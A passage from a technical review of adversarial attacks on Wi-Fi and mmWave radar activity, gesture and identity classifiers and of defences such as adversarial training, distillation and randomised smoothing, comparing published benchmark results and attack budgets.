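Ordinary adversarial training supplies most of the protection, raising accuracy under the double-loop attack from 18.5% to 74.9%. Distillation adds another 5.1 points and recovers 2.1 of the 3.4 points of clean accuracy lost to adversarial training. This gain is useful for a device too small to run the teacher, although the evidence is a single figure for each model.

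The table also shows that FGSM lowers the accuracy of both defended networks more than either iterative attack does, so the iterative attacks failed to find stronger perturbations within their limit. The distilled student's accuracy against a capable attacker is therefore at most 79.4%, and a combination of attacks would probably lower it further.

*Attention-based Adversarial Robust Distillation in Radio Signal Classifications for Low-Power IoT Devices* (2025), which also concerns radio communication, applies a similar idea to transformers, networks that use "attention" to weigh the parts of a signal against one another. A compact transformer learns to reproduce the attention map that a large, robust transformer produces for attacked signals.

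Neither kind of distillation appears to have been tested as a defence for Wi-Fi or radar sensing in work published in 2025 or 2026. Defensive distillation would probably mask gradients there as it did on images, because activity and gesture classifiers normally end in a softmax. A developer who distilled a gesture recogniser and tested it only with attacks that use the gradient of its loss could see success rates close to zero even though the decision boundary had not moved. The masking would not stop an eavesdropper like the one in the study by Yin and colleagues, who trains a surrogate on intercepted signals and never uses the victim's gradients. Distillation from a robust teacher is more promising for small sensing devices, but the communication results do not show how much of the teacher's robustness a sensing model would keep.

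## Adversarial training for mmWave radar sensing

In the Wi-Fi experiments by Yin and colleagues and in *SecureSense*, the attacks changed the CSI amplitudes that go straight into the classifier. In a mmWave radar, the received signal first passes through several Fourier transforms and often a threshold test, so a developer has to choose the step at which to create adversarial examples for training. There is also much less evidence on adversarial training for mmWave radar than for Wi-Fi. *Robustness of Deep Neural Networks for Micro-Doppler Radar Classification* (Czerkawski, Clemente and colleagues, 2024) provides the most detailed measurements of adversarial training on radar recordings of people. The radar it used transmits chirps, as mmWave sensors do, but the paper does not describe it as a mmWave device.

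### A waveform the radar controls

A Wi-Fi sensing system often relies on a transmitter that belongs to somebody else. In *The micro-Doppler Attack Against AI-based Human Activity Classification from Wireless Signals*, Loupa, Argyriou and Liu (2025) simulated a transmitter that exploits this by adding a false Doppler shift of 50 to 200 Hz to its signal. The shift takes a new value for every frame, which blurs the velocity pattern of anyone the signal bounces off. The attack reduced a network's accuracy on scenes with pedestrians and cyclists from 88.5% to below 10%.

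A mmWave radar transmits its own chirps and compares each echo with the chirp it sent, so an attacker cannot redesign the waveform. The attacker can still transmit a false echo, but it has to line up with the radar's chirps. A timing error of Δτ shifts the false echo's apparent range by c·Δτ/2. For the radar in *Beyond Gait*, which has range cells of 8.4 centimetres, an error of 0.56 nanoseconds puts the echo in the wrong cell. According to *Adversarial Robustness of Near-Field Millimeter-Wave Imaging under Waveform-Domain Attacks* (Dorje, Madden et al., 2026), today's low-cost mmWave hardware does not support the synchronisation such attacks need.

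A radar can make attacks harder by varying its chirps unpredictably, which requires no change to the classifier. Han and colleagues list robust waveform design and secure model training as defences. But varying the chirps does little against a passive reflector, which sends back the radar's own chirp and needs no synchronisation. Geng and colleagues describe attackers who use a simulator to work out where to place tags that absorb the signal, reflect it or change its polarisation.

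### Where to create the training examples

*Spoofing Wireless Sensing with Metasurface-based Physical Deepfakes* (Kortz, Natarajkumar and colleagues, 2026) describes sensing as a chain in which an event produces a signal, the sensor turns it into a measurement, processing extracts features, and a classifier assigns a label. In a mmWave radar, the measurement is the digitised echo, and the features are usually a heatmap (a range-Doppler map or a spectrogram) or a point cloud.

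If s is the digitised echo, h the processing and f the classifier, a trainer who works on the raw signal looks for

max_(‖δ‖≤ε) L( f(h(s + δ)), y )

whereas a trainer who works on the heatmap looks for

max_(‖η‖≤ε) L( f(h(s) + η), y )

In the second case, η can be any pattern within the size limit. An over-the-air attacker can produce only patterns that a change to the echo would cause, which have the form h(s + δ) − h(s).

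The raw-signal version requires computing gradients through the signal processing. Fourier transforms are weighted sums, so they are easy to differentiate. Dorje and colleagues do this for radar imaging, the technique behind airport body scanners. They treat the whole path from received waveform to image as one differentiable function and use gradient descent to find a signal that makes the scanner reconstruct a false image. Each of their scans has 31,250 antenna positions with 256 samples each, or 8 million samples. The attacker chooses only one strength and one phase per position, so the attack has far fewer free values than the data.

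The study used waveforms recorded with real 76–81 GHz radars but simulated the attacks. Of the ten reconstruction algorithms tested, the deep-learning ones resisted the attacks better than the classical ones, so the processing can affect robustness before the data reach a classifier. A defender could use the same kind of gradient to create training examples for an activity recogniser, although the study concerns images, not activity labels.

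Training on heatmaps is simpler, because FGSM and PGD apply to them as they do to photographs. It is suited to defending against attackers who edit finished heatmaps, which they can do at two of the three points of entry that Ozbulak and colleagues consider: while the frames travel from the radar to a server, and just before they reach the classifier. The third point of entry is when the radar generates the frames.

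Adversarial examples made on heatmaps match attacks on the echo less well. Czerkawski and colleagues compute their spectrograms from windows of 64 samples that advance by 16 samples, so a change to one sample affects four successive windows, but PGD on the finished spectrogram can alter one column without changing its neighbours. A small physical change can also cause a large change in the heatmap. If an echo of strength 0.8 moves into the next cell, both cells change by 0.8, which is eight times the limit of 0.1 per value that Czerkawski and colleagues use.

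Producing a point cloud adds a threshold test, which keeps only cells whose echo is strong enough. If a cell's echo is 5% above the threshold, weakening it by 4% leaves the point in the cloud, but weakening it by 6% removes it. The gradient does not capture this jump. A trainer can replace the threshold with a smooth approximation when computing gradients, or can move, add and delete points directly. Moving every point by a centimetre imitates malware that edits the cloud, but an attacker who changes the echo is more likely to make points appear, disappear or jump between cells.

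Gopalakrishnan and Hailes tested universal perturbations with a tenth of the signal's power on two Wi-Fi activity datasets. Realism constraints on the perturbations lowered the average attack success rate from 59.1% to 30.3% on one dataset and from 72.3% to 20.5% on the other. A radar model trained against unconstrained heatmap changes may therefore lose clean accuracy by learning to resist perturbations that no over-the-air attacker could produce.

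Adversarial training at any stage cannot help if an attacker reproduces the complete signal of a real movement, as Kortz and colleagues attempt with a programmable reflector. The classifier then labels its input correctly, even though nobody in the room is moving.

### Attacks on gesture and activity recognisers

Ozbulak and colleagues measured how easily an attacker can fool radar networks that recognise six hand gestures, such as swiping left and thumbs up. Their dataset has 2,347 recordings of nine people, and nobody appears in both the training and test sets. Every attack digitally altered range-Doppler frames to make the network predict a particular wrong gesture. The table gives the ranges of success rates over different pairs of networks. The first column of results is for BIM, the iterative form of FGSM.

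| What the attacker has | BIM on all frames | Changes to padding only |
|---|---|---|
| The whole model | 100% | 74–84% |
| Its architecture and recordings of other people | 35–79% | 51–68% |
| Its training data but not its architecture | 28–35% | 28–48% |
| Only similar data and a similar model | 19–30% | 25–41% |

The white-box perturbations were tiny. A clip contains 504,000 values between 0 and 1, and the median perturbation for the smaller network had a norm of 0.79. Spread evenly, this changes each value by about 0.001, less than a third of one brightness level in an ordinary digital image. The black-box rates partly reflect a time limit that Ozbulak and colleagues placed on the attacker, so they could be higher with more time.

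The last column concerns a weakness in how the system prepares its data. The network expects 50 frames, so the system pads shorter clips with copies of a typical frame. An attacker can change the classification by altering only these padding frames. Adversarial training could include such examples, but it would be simpler for the system to write its own padding immediately before classification, which would overwrite the attacker's changes.

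*Universal Targeted Adversarial Attacks Against mmWave-Based Human Activity Recognition* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2024) studies white-box and black-box attacks on two common types of mmWave activity recogniser. One type takes heatmaps as input, and the other takes voxels, small boxes into which the system divides the space in front of the radar. The perturbations are universal and targeted, so a single pattern pushes many recordings towards one chosen label.

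A defender may not need separate training against universal perturbations. A model that withstands every perturbation up to a certain size also withstands a universal one of that size, if both enter the processing pipeline at the same stage. But universal perturbations may be larger than the ones used in training, and a defence trained on heatmaps does not directly protect a voxel model.

### Adversarial training on radar recordings

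Czerkawski and colleagues used a public dataset of 1,752 radar recordings of six activities: walking, sitting down, standing up, picking up an object, drinking and falling. They trained on half of the recordings, used a quarter to decide when to stop training, and tested on the remaining quarter. The test set had about 438 recordings, so one percentage point in their results is about four recordings. Each input is a spectrogram with 128 velocity bins and 128 time steps, stored as real and imaginary parts.

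Two convolutional networks, a larger one (A) and a smaller one (B), were each trained in four ways: normally, on PGD examples, on copies shifted slightly in time, and on both. They were tested against PGD with 20 iterations and a limit of 0.1 per value, and against the most damaging shift of up to 20 time steps, each lasting about 4 to 8 milliseconds. All changes were made digitally to real recordings.

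| Network and training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under worst time shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, ordinary | 86% | 0% | 76% |
| A, adversarial | 79% | 20% | 58% |
| A, time shifts | 91% | 4% | 84% |
| A, adversarial and time shifts | 90% | 32% | 81% |
| B, ordinary | 89% | 0% | 77% |
| B, adversarial | 84% | 40% | 78% |
| B, time shifts | 78% | 0% | 70% |
| B, adversarial and time shifts | 84% | 35% | 74% |

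PGD made the ordinary networks misclassify every test recording. Czerkawski and colleagues had added Gaussian noise as powerful as the signal to the networks' input to prevent overfitting, but the noise gave no protection against a computed perturbation. Goodfellow and colleagues had found much the same with random noise on handwritten digits.

Adversarial training helped, but not enough for practical use. Network A's 20% accuracy is little better than guessing among six equally common activities, and even network B mislabels three recordings in five. Training also lowered clean accuracy by seven points for A and five for B. These results look worse than those of the Wi-Fi sign-language recogniser, but the studies measure perturbations in different units, so the comparison does not show that radar is harder to defend.

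Adding time shifts to adversarial training raised network A's clean accuracy almost to the level reached with time shifts alone, and also made the network more robust to PGD. The training set had fewer than 900 recordings, so the shifted copies probably reduced overfitting. Network B did not benefit, and Czerkawski and colleagues suggest that it is too small to learn from the extra variety.

Adversarial training on its own made network A much more sensitive to time shifts, with accuracy falling from 76% to 58%. A shift of a tenth of a second hardly changes what a person is doing, but it can change individual spectrogram values by far more than 0.1, so training within that limit does not ensure robustness to the shift. Shifts in velocity had an even stronger effect on the ordinary networks. When Czerkawski and colleagues moved the spectrogram of someone picking up an object along the velocity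 axis, both networks classified it as walking with high confidence, so an attacker who can add a Doppler shift to the echo would not need PGD to cause such an error.

Perturbations computed on one network were also tested on the other. Network A, trained on both adversarial and shifted examples, kept 86% accuracy against perturbations from an ordinary version of B but only 69% against those from an adversarially trained B. This matches the earlier CIFAR-10 result, in which an adversarially trained surrogate produced the stronger attack. But the adversarially trained B was less accurate against perturbations from an ordinary A (63%) than against those from an adversarially trained A (76%). A black-box test should therefore include both kinds of surrogate.

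PGD was the only gradient attack tested, so all these robust accuracies are upper limits. Each figure comes from a single trained network. The split balanced activities between the training and test recordings, but the paper does not mention putting different people in each set, as Ozbulak and colleagues did. Clean accuracy could be lower for people who are not in the training data.

### Changing what the network receives

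Czerkawski and colleagues repeated the experiment with cadence-velocity diagrams. To make one, the system applies a Fourier transform over time to each velocity row of the spectrogram and keeps only the magnitude. The diagram shows how often each velocity recurs, for example as an arm swings, but not when the movement began.

| Network and training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under worst time shift |
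|---|---|---|---|
| A, ordinary | 88% | 58% | 85% |
| A, adversarial | 87% | 81% | 83% |
| B, ordinary | 85% | 27% | 86% |
| B, adversarial | 87% | 80% | 86% |

These are the study's best results for adversarial training on radar data. Accuracy under PGD is at least twice as high as with spectrograms, and clean accuracy barely changes. Czerkawski and colleagues conclude that discarding the timing forces the network to learn more reliable features. The results under time shifts support this conclusion because they do not depend on any perturbation limit.

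The PGD comparison is less certain because part of the improvement may come from a weaker attack. If the attack altered the diagram, a limit of 0.1 may be much stricter than the same limit on the spectrogram. Changes of 0.1 at each of the 128 time steps in a spectrogram row can add up to 12.8 in one cell of the diagram, or to 1.1 if the system divides the transform by √128. A fair test would perturb the spectrogram or the raw signal in both cases, then compute the diagram from the perturbed input.

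### Automotive radar

Comparable results for other radar tasks are scarce. Retraining reduced the errors of the mmWave beam predictors that Kuzlu and colleagues studied, but those networks steer a communication signal and are not used for sensing. There appear to be no published measurements of adversarial training on radar data for gesture recognition or vital signs.

Research on radar in cars has concentrated on attacks. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applied three simulated perturbations to radar point clouds and measured the effect on five models that combine radar with a camera. Object detection suffered little. Zhou and colleagues explain that the models depend mainly on the camera and filter the sparse radar points or give them less weight. The attacks did not use the models' gradients, so a white-box attacker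 might do more damage. Zhou and colleagues recommend attack-aware training for future models, but note that adversarial training takes a lot of computation and can fail against new kinds of attack.

Detectors that rely on radar alone are more vulnerable to attack. Small metal reflectors on the back of a car can hide it from a neural detector in more than 90% of frames, including in tests on real roads. Retraining the detector reduced the attack's success rate against simulated targets from 92% to 34%. The retraining randomly varied the echoes from the parts of the car that mattered most to the detector, and added a penalty to the loss when those parts mattered much more than the rest.

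The training changes were random, not computed against the current weights, so this is not adversarial training in the strict sense. It does use knowledge of the attack, since the reflectors work by covering the few areas the detector depends on. A car that disappears in a third of frames is still a serious hazard, and the retrained detector has not been tested against real reflectors on a road. No published work appears to report the robust accuracy of an adversarially trained radar model against physically transmitted or reflected attacks.

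### What could carry over from Wi-Fi

Nobody appears to have tested selective adversarial training on radar sensing data, but the reasons for trying it do not depend on the sensor. Some radar recordings are closer to a decision boundary than others. For example, a small time shift made network A misclassify picking up an object as sitting down. As with GAIRAT, a model trained using a PGD-based selection rule should be tested against a different attack.

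The consistency loss in *SecureSense* needs only class probabilities, so a developer could use it unchanged with heatmaps or point clouds. With radar, the developer could also require the model to give the same answer for clean, perturbed and time-shifted versions of a clip, which would address the weakness that adversarial training left in network A. All these methods assume correct activity labels, but label flipping, the subject of *Securing Contrastive mmWave-based Human Activity Recognition against Adversarial Label Flipping* (2026), makes some labels wrong.

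The strong protection that adversarial training gave Wi-Fi models against transferred perturbations may not extend to radar. Perturbations from an ordinary surrogate almost never fooled the adversarially trained Wi-Fi models of Yin and colleagues, but those from an ordinary network A lowered the accuracy of the adversarially trained radar network B from 84% to 63%. The radar attacker had an easier task, with a new perturbation for each recording and a surrogate trained on the same data, but the difference is large enough that protection against transfer needs to be tested separately for radar.

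Numerical settings from Wi-Fi depend on CSI and need replacing for radar. A training PSR of 0.001 for CSI amplitudes has no direct equivalent in a heatmap on a logarithmic scale or in a list of point coordinates. The finding that an attacker with access to one antenna does limited damage also depends on CSI, which keeps each antenna's readings separate. A radar that computes angles combines the signals from all its antennas in a Fourier transform, so tampering with one antenna can alter every angle cell.

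## How the defences hold up under stronger tests

The Wi-Fi defences described so far were tested against fairly weak attacks. Yin and colleagues used a power ratio of at most 0.0005 in attacks with full access to the model, and *SecureSense* was tested only against single-step FGSM attacks. In November 2025, Gopalakrishnan and Hailes of University College London published a benchmark with much stronger attacks. In a later revision of the benchmark, adversarially retrained activity recognisers mislabel most recordings under attack.

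### Retraining at 20 dB, testing at 10 dB

The revised benchmark covers five network architectures and four public datasets. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes retrain the networks on perturbations at a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB (a PSR of 0.01). They then test the networks at 10 dB (a PSR of 0.1), using APGD with 200 steps and ten random starting points. The attacker can therefore compute about 2,000 gradients per recording, compared with three in the strongest PGD attack on the undefended sign-language recogniser.

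On one activity dataset, the retrained networks label 95.2% of clean recordings correctly, but only 36.3% under attack. On the other, accuracy falls from 84.4% to 9.0%. The attack thus overturns about 62% of the correct answers on the first dataset and 89% on the second. Results differ widely between architectures, so a developer can't assume that a particular network will match these figures.

An accuracy of 9.0% is worse than guessing among six or seven activities, which suggests that the attack used in the test worked. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, recommends checking that a large enough perturbation reduces accuracy to the level of guessing. An untargeted attack can reduce accuracy further because it pushes every recording away from its correct label. If gradient masking had been severe enough to block the attack, accuracy would have been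 higher.

The test is also harsh because its perturbations have ten times the power of those used in retraining, so a network may fail it even if retraining worked as intended. For example, if the nearest decision boundary to a recording is at 15% of the recording's norm, the network withstands every perturbation at the retraining level of 20 dB, where the limit is 10% of the norm, but not the worst one at the test level of 10 dB, where the limit is 31.6%.

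The first version of the benchmark used the same 20 dB budget for training and testing, and its results were much better. It used a University of Toronto dataset of seven activities and two datasets from Nanyang Technological University (NTU), one of six activities and one of 14 people's gaits. The table gives macro F1 scores, which account for missed recordings and false labels in each class and are averaged over the classes. In each cell, the first score is for clean recordings and the second for attacked ones.

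| Networks and training | Toronto activities | NTU activities | NTU gait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger, adversarial training | 97.8 / 89.0 | 97.6 / 84.2 | 98.4 / 91.2 |
| Larger, TRADES | 96.4 / 86.4 | 96.3 / 85.5 | 97.9 / 89.0 |
| Smaller, adversarial training | 75.4 / 59.5 | 95.0 / 76.3 | 91.8 / 72.0 |
| Smaller, TRADES | 85.9 / 62.2 | 95.1 / 78.1 | 91.4 / 67.0 |

Gopalakrishnan and Hailes concluded from these results that TRADES gives a better balance between clean and robust performance. This conclusion holds for the smaller networks on the Toronto data, where TRADES improves both scores. For the larger networks, it lowers the clean score on all three datasets and raises the score under attack on only one.

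### Is identification really harder to attack?

For identification, robust accuracy in the revised benchmark is near 99%, but only against targeted attacks, which are harder to carry out than the untargeted ones used on activity recognition. For example, suppose an attacker has a budget of 40 units, and Alice's data is 20 units from the boundary with Bob and 60 from the boundary with Carol. An untargeted attack can succeed by making the system mistake Alice for Bob, but a targeted attack that has to make it mistake her for Carol can't.

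The first version used both goals on all three datasets, so it can show how much the goal matters. These are the average success rates of white-box attacks on undefended networks:

| Attacker's goal | Toronto activities | NTU activities | NTU gait |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chosen wrong label (PGD) | 57.4% | 47.6% | 33.8% |
| Any wrong label (PGD and DeepFool) | 67.1% | 61.3% | 57.4% |

Identification looks much safer than activity recognition under targeted attacks, but the difference shrinks to between four and ten points under untargeted ones. The rows also include different attacks, so the attacker's goal may not explain the whole change. Even so, the 99% is good evidence only that it is hard to make the system mistake one person for a specific other person. It is little evidence that the system can resist an attacker, such as a burglar, who may only need to go unrecognised.

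### Two answers about model size

In the first version, smaller networks were less robust than larger ones, but the revision reports that simple architectures consistently resist attacks better than high-capacity sequence and vision models. A developer choosing a network for a router or a cheap sensor would draw opposite conclusions from the two versions.

The three small networks in the first version had 29,000 to 82,000 parameters, and the three larger ones had 227,000 to 11 million. Unlike the larger networks, the small ones all began with the same kind of encoder, pretrained to compress and reconstruct recordings. Compression may have removed details that would have helped the classifier resist an attack. The shared design also helped attackers, since 10 dB perturbations computed on one small network fooled another 83% of the time, compared with 16% between larger networks.

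Before adversarial training, there was only weak evidence that network size affected robustness. White-box attacks succeeded on average 5 to 15 percentage points more often against the small networks than against the larger ones, but the standard deviation across settings was around 40 points. The difference was clearer after adversarial training. On the Toronto data, attacks succeeded 26.1% of the time against the small networks and 12.2% against the larger ones, with standard deviations below 3 points.

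The revision tests five architectures instead of six, adds a fourth dataset, uses recordings with fewer values, and replaces PGD with APGD, a stronger attack. The stronger attack could change the ranking if PGD had overestimated the robustness of some large networks, and so could the different choice of architectures. Neither version isolates the effect of size by testing narrow and wide copies of the same network, so the safest reading is that architecture matters and parameter count does not predict robustness.

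### Perturbations a radio channel could produce

A digital attacker can change each CSI amplitude independently, but a physical change in the room affects many of them together. Signals on neighbouring subcarriers travel along the same paths, people move little between packets, and nearby antennas pick up overlapping reflections. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes build these regularities into the attack by adjusting the perturbation after every gradient step. The first version of this adjustment has four main steps.

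1. Blend each subcarrier's perturbation with those of its neighbours. One option gives subcarriers at frequencies fᵢ and fⱼ a weight of exp(−(2πτ|fᵢ − fⱼ|)²), where τ is the delay spread, a measure of how far apart in time the echoes arrive.
2. Smooth the perturbation over time, to respect the limited speed of human movement.
3. Mix the antennas according to the correlations between them in clean recordings.
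4. Rescale the result to the permitted power.

An additional penalty keeps the attacked recordings statistically similar to clean ones.

If the blend gives each subcarrier half the weight and each neighbour a quarter, a perturbation that alternates between +1 and −1 from one subcarrier to the next cancels out, because ½ − ¼ − ¼ = 0. A perturbation that raises all the subcarriers by 1 is unchanged. The attacker therefore loses fine patterns, which a network may be sensitive to but a moving body rarely produces. Step 4 restores the lost power, so any fall in the success rate comes from the perturbation's shape, not its size.

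In the revised benchmark, the constraints lowered attack success on one dataset from 75.4% to 19.3%. In the first version, they lowered PGD's average success rate from 34–57%, depending on the dataset, to 1% or less. This difference suggests that the outcome depends heavily on how the attack handles the constraints.

The first version's method probably understates what a constrained attacker can do. Its repeated blending keeps smoothing a perturbation that is already smooth, which can undo some of the attack's progress. A true projection would leave a permitted perturbation unchanged and move any other to the nearest permitted one. An attacker could instead write the perturbation as δ = Cz, where C is the blending matrix, and follow the gradient with respect to z, so that every candidate is smooth from the start.

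Gopalakrishnan and Hailes also see a benefit in the extra computation that constraints require of the attacker. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), which circumvented seven published defences, rejects this kind of argument. If an attack takes ten seconds instead of one and still succeeds, the model is no more robust. The constraints do apply to over-the-air attackers, who cannot choose each amplitude freely. They apply to malware that edits the CSI only if the system checks whether its input is physically plausible.

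### A guarantee from random noise

Passing a test shows only that a defence resisted the attack used, however strong that attack was. Randomised smoothing offers a guarantee instead. It adds Gaussian noise to many copies of a recording, runs an ordinary classifier on each copy, and returns the most common label.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how large a perturbation this vote can withstand. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, p_A the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. No perturbation with a norm below

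r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can change the result. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. It is 0 for a probability of 0.5, 1.28 for 0.9 and 2.33 for 0.99. If 90% of noisy copies say "falling" and 10% say "walking", the certified radius r is 1.28σ.

The proof considers the worst classifier that would give the same votes. An attacker's perturbation δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. The shift does most harm if the classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to it, and in that case the probability of the original label drops to

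Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ)

With two labels, the original one keeps its majority as long as this value is above one half, that is, when ‖δ‖ is less than σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A). The argument makes no assumption about the network or the attack algorithm, so a better algorithm cannot break the guarantee.

In practice, the system has to estimate p_A from a limited number of copies. Cohen and colleagues use 100 copies to guess the winning label and 100,000 more to find a lower bound for its probability. Even if all n copies agree, the lower bound is only α^(1/n), where α is the accepted chance of a false certificate. Each extra copy therefore adds less to the certified radius than the one before. At α = 0.001, a unanimous vote certifies a radius of 1.50σ with 100 copies, 2.46σ with 1,000 and 3.81σ with 100,000.

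Certifying one CIFAR-10 image took 15 seconds on a graphics card. Predicting a label without a certificate needs fewer copies, but the system abstains when the vote is too close to be statistically reliable. It abstained on 12% of ImageNet photographs with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can also force the system to abstain by bringing the vote close to even, which in a fall detector could prevent an alarm as effectively as a wrong label.

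These problems persist in later work. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) aims to reduce both the number of copies and the need to train the classifier on noise. *LipNeXt* (2026), which develops a method with deterministic guarantees, argues that smoothing is unsuitable for security-critical systems even with a false-certificate rate below 0.1%. For Wi-Fi sensing, the small certified radius is a bigger problem.

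### Smoothed sign-language recognisers

Yin and colleagues trained six smoothed versions of their sign-language recogniser with different amounts of noise. They expressed the certified radius r relative to the signal as a PSR of (r/‖x‖)², where ‖x‖ is the norm of the recording. They then measured certified accuracy, the share of test recordings that the model labels correctly with a certified PSR above a given value.

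| Noise power divided by signal power | Clean accuracy | Certified at a PSR of 0.00005 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 97.9% | 27% |
| 0.3 | 98.5% | 40% |
| 0.4 | 98.1% | 57% |
| 0.5 | 98.8% | 70.1% |
| 1.0 | 92.5% | 48% |
| 1.5 | 85.9% | 26% |

More noise (a larger σ) enlarges the certificate, but too much hides the gesture and makes the votes less decisive. The best compromise is noise with half the signal's power. Clean accuracy at that level matches the ordinary model's 98.6%, while the mildest adversarial training reduced it to 93.1%.

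The certificate covers far weaker perturbations than the noise might suggest. The noise has 10,000 times the power of a perturbation at 0.00005, or 100 times its length. The formula for r explains why. Noise spreads over all d values of a recording, but an attacker can concentrate on the single most harmful direction, in which the noise has a standard deviation of only σ. If ξ_noise is the noise power relative to the signal, then

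certified PSR = ξ_noise · (r/σ)² / d

For 18,000 amplitudes and a noise power of 0.5, certifying a PSR of 0.00005 requires r = 1.34σ, so the correct sign must get about 91% of the votes. Even a unanimous vote of 100,000 copies certifies a PSR of only about 0.0004 at α = 0.001.

Yin and colleagues also attacked the best smoothed model at a PSR of 0.0005, which is above that ceiling. FGSM succeeded 7% of the time, DeepFool 13.8% and PGD 29.1%, so accuracy under PGD was about 70%. The most damaging attack in the same test reduced accuracy to 47% for the PGD-trained model and 23% for the FGSM-trained model, so smoothing did best by this measure. Universal perturbations transferred from another room succeeded less than 2% of the time against smoothing, about the same as against adversarial training.

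DeepFool normally does at least as well as PGD against this recogniser, but its weak result here calls for some caution because the attack stops as soon as the input crosses the decision boundary. Just past the boundary, noise can push many copies back to the original side, so the vote may not change. A suitable attack would average its gradients over many noisy copies and continue until the vote changed. Yin and colleagues do not describe such an attack, so the 70% is an upper limit.

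### When certified accuracy exceeds robust accuracy

Certified accuracy is a lower bound on a model's accuracy under any attack within a given perturbation limit. Robust accuracy measured in an experiment is an upper bound, because an attack that wasn't tried might reduce it further. For the same model and perturbation limit, certified accuracy therefore can't exceed measured robust accuracy, apart from rare statistical errors, but it can easily be higher if the two are measured at different limits.

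Suppose 90 of 100 recordings are more than 1 unit from the decision boundary, but only 10 are more than 40 units from it. A certificate at a radius of 1 could give an accuracy of 90%, while a strong attack with a limit of 40 would reduce accuracy to 10%. Both figures are correct, but the defence gives little protection against the larger attack.

The revised University College London benchmark is an extreme case, with a certified radius that stays close to 0.59. This would be expected if almost every vote were unanimous, because σ and the number of copies would then determine the radius. The radius would therefore be a poor measure of how far individual recordings are from the boundary.

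A radius of 0.59 is very small for Wi-Fi recordings. In the first version of their paper, Gopalakrishnan and Hailes standardised the amplitudes, giving each subcarrier a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. If they did the same in the revision, a recording with d values has a norm of about √d.

| | 14,000 values | 85,500 values |
|---|---|---|
| Norm of the recording | 118 | 292 |
| Longest perturbation at 10 dB | 37 | 92 |
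| Certified radius | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Certified PSR | 0.000025 | 0.000004 |

The perturbations in the 10 dB attack are 63 to 157 times larger than those the certificate covers, so a high certified accuracy is consistent with a robust accuracy of 9.0%. The two figures may also describe different models, since the certificate applies to a vote over noisy copies of each recording, not to a retrained network that classifies each recording once.

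The 70.1% in the sign-language study is certified against perturbations 2 to 12 times stronger, in relative power, than those covered by the 0.59 radius. But both certificates cover only perturbations more than a thousand times weaker in power than the 10 dB attack, so neither applies to that attack.

### Comparing the attack budgets

The main results on training-based defences look contradictory until the perturbation budgets are placed next to them.

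| Experiment | Training PSR | Test PSR | Attack | Result under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues, PGD-trained | 0.001 | 0.0005 | DeepFool | 47% accuracy |
| First benchmark, larger networks | 0.01 | 0.01 | PGD | F1 of 84 to 91 |
| *SecureSense*, activities | about 0.09 | about 0.09 | one FGSM step | 80.3% accuracy |
| Revised benchmark, activities | 0.01 | 0.1 | APGD, 200 steps, ten starts | 36.3% and 9.0% accuracy |

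The 10 dB test allows perturbations with 200 times the relative power, or 14 times the length, of those in the main sign-language test. Its perturbation budget is also ten times the one used in retraining, whereas Yin and colleagues tested at half their retraining budget. The low accuracy in the revised benchmark therefore doesn't contradict the gains they found. *SecureSense* used perturbations of about the same power as the 10 dB test, assuming its inputs were standardised, but generated them in only a single step.

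The factor of 200 is approximate because the PSR depends on normalisation. Yin and colleagues plot an example recording with amplitudes between about 0.4 and 1.0, so it still includes the constant level that standardising removes. Suppose the amplitudes have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2. Their total power is 1.04, of which the variation contributes 0.04. A perturbation at a PSR of 0.0005 then has 1.3% of the power of the variation, and the 10 dB test is about 8 times stronger instead of 200.

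The true factor depends on the recordings. Different budgets probably still explain much of the contrast, but part of it may come from the tasks. Sign-language training collapsed at a PSR of 0.005, while retraining at 0.01 left usable activity recognisers. There is much less room between classes with 276 signs than with six activities, and the perturbation of the sign data may also be larger than its nominal PSR suggests.

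### What a fair test must report

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends stating the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and assuming that the attacker knows the defence. In wireless sensing, researchers should also state whether the perturbation enters over the air, in the CSI or just before the classifier, and which physical constraints apply there. Comparisons between tasks should use the same attack goal. If identification is tested against a targeted attack, activity recognition should be too, and both should also be tested against an untargeted attack.

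Researchers should report the budget as a PSR, along with the normalisation, the point in the processing at which they calculate it, and ideally the perturbation's power relative to the variation caused by movement. A curve of accuracy against budget is much more useful than accuracy at a single budget. It should cover the training budget and several larger ones, up to the point where accuracy falls to chance. Such a curve from either Wi-Fi study would have made most of the conversions above unnecessary.

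The number of attack steps is not enough to judge an attack's strength. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* compared attacks on 43 image models. The best version of PGD with a fixed step size left an average accuracy of 54.84%. APGD with the same loss left 54.00%, and APGD with a different loss left 48.53%. That loss is

DLR = −(ℓ_y − max_(i≠y) ℓᵢ) / (ℓ₍₁₎ − ℓ₍₃₎)

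where ℓ_y is the logit of the correct label and ℓ₍₁₎ and ℓ₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest logits. Multiplying all the logits by a constant leaves it unchanged, so a defence can't weaken the attack merely by making its logits very large or very small. The full combination of attacks lowered the reported accuracy of 13 published models by more than 10 points. Researchers should therefore name the loss as well as the steps and starting points.

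Standard attacks are a minimum test, because a defence can have weaknesses they don't exploit. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) looked for likely weaknesses in the paper and code of each defence it examined, then designed an attack around them. An adaptive attack on *SecureSense* might maximise the disagreement between clean and attacked predictions that training was meant to reduce. An adaptive attack on a smoothed model would target the vote.

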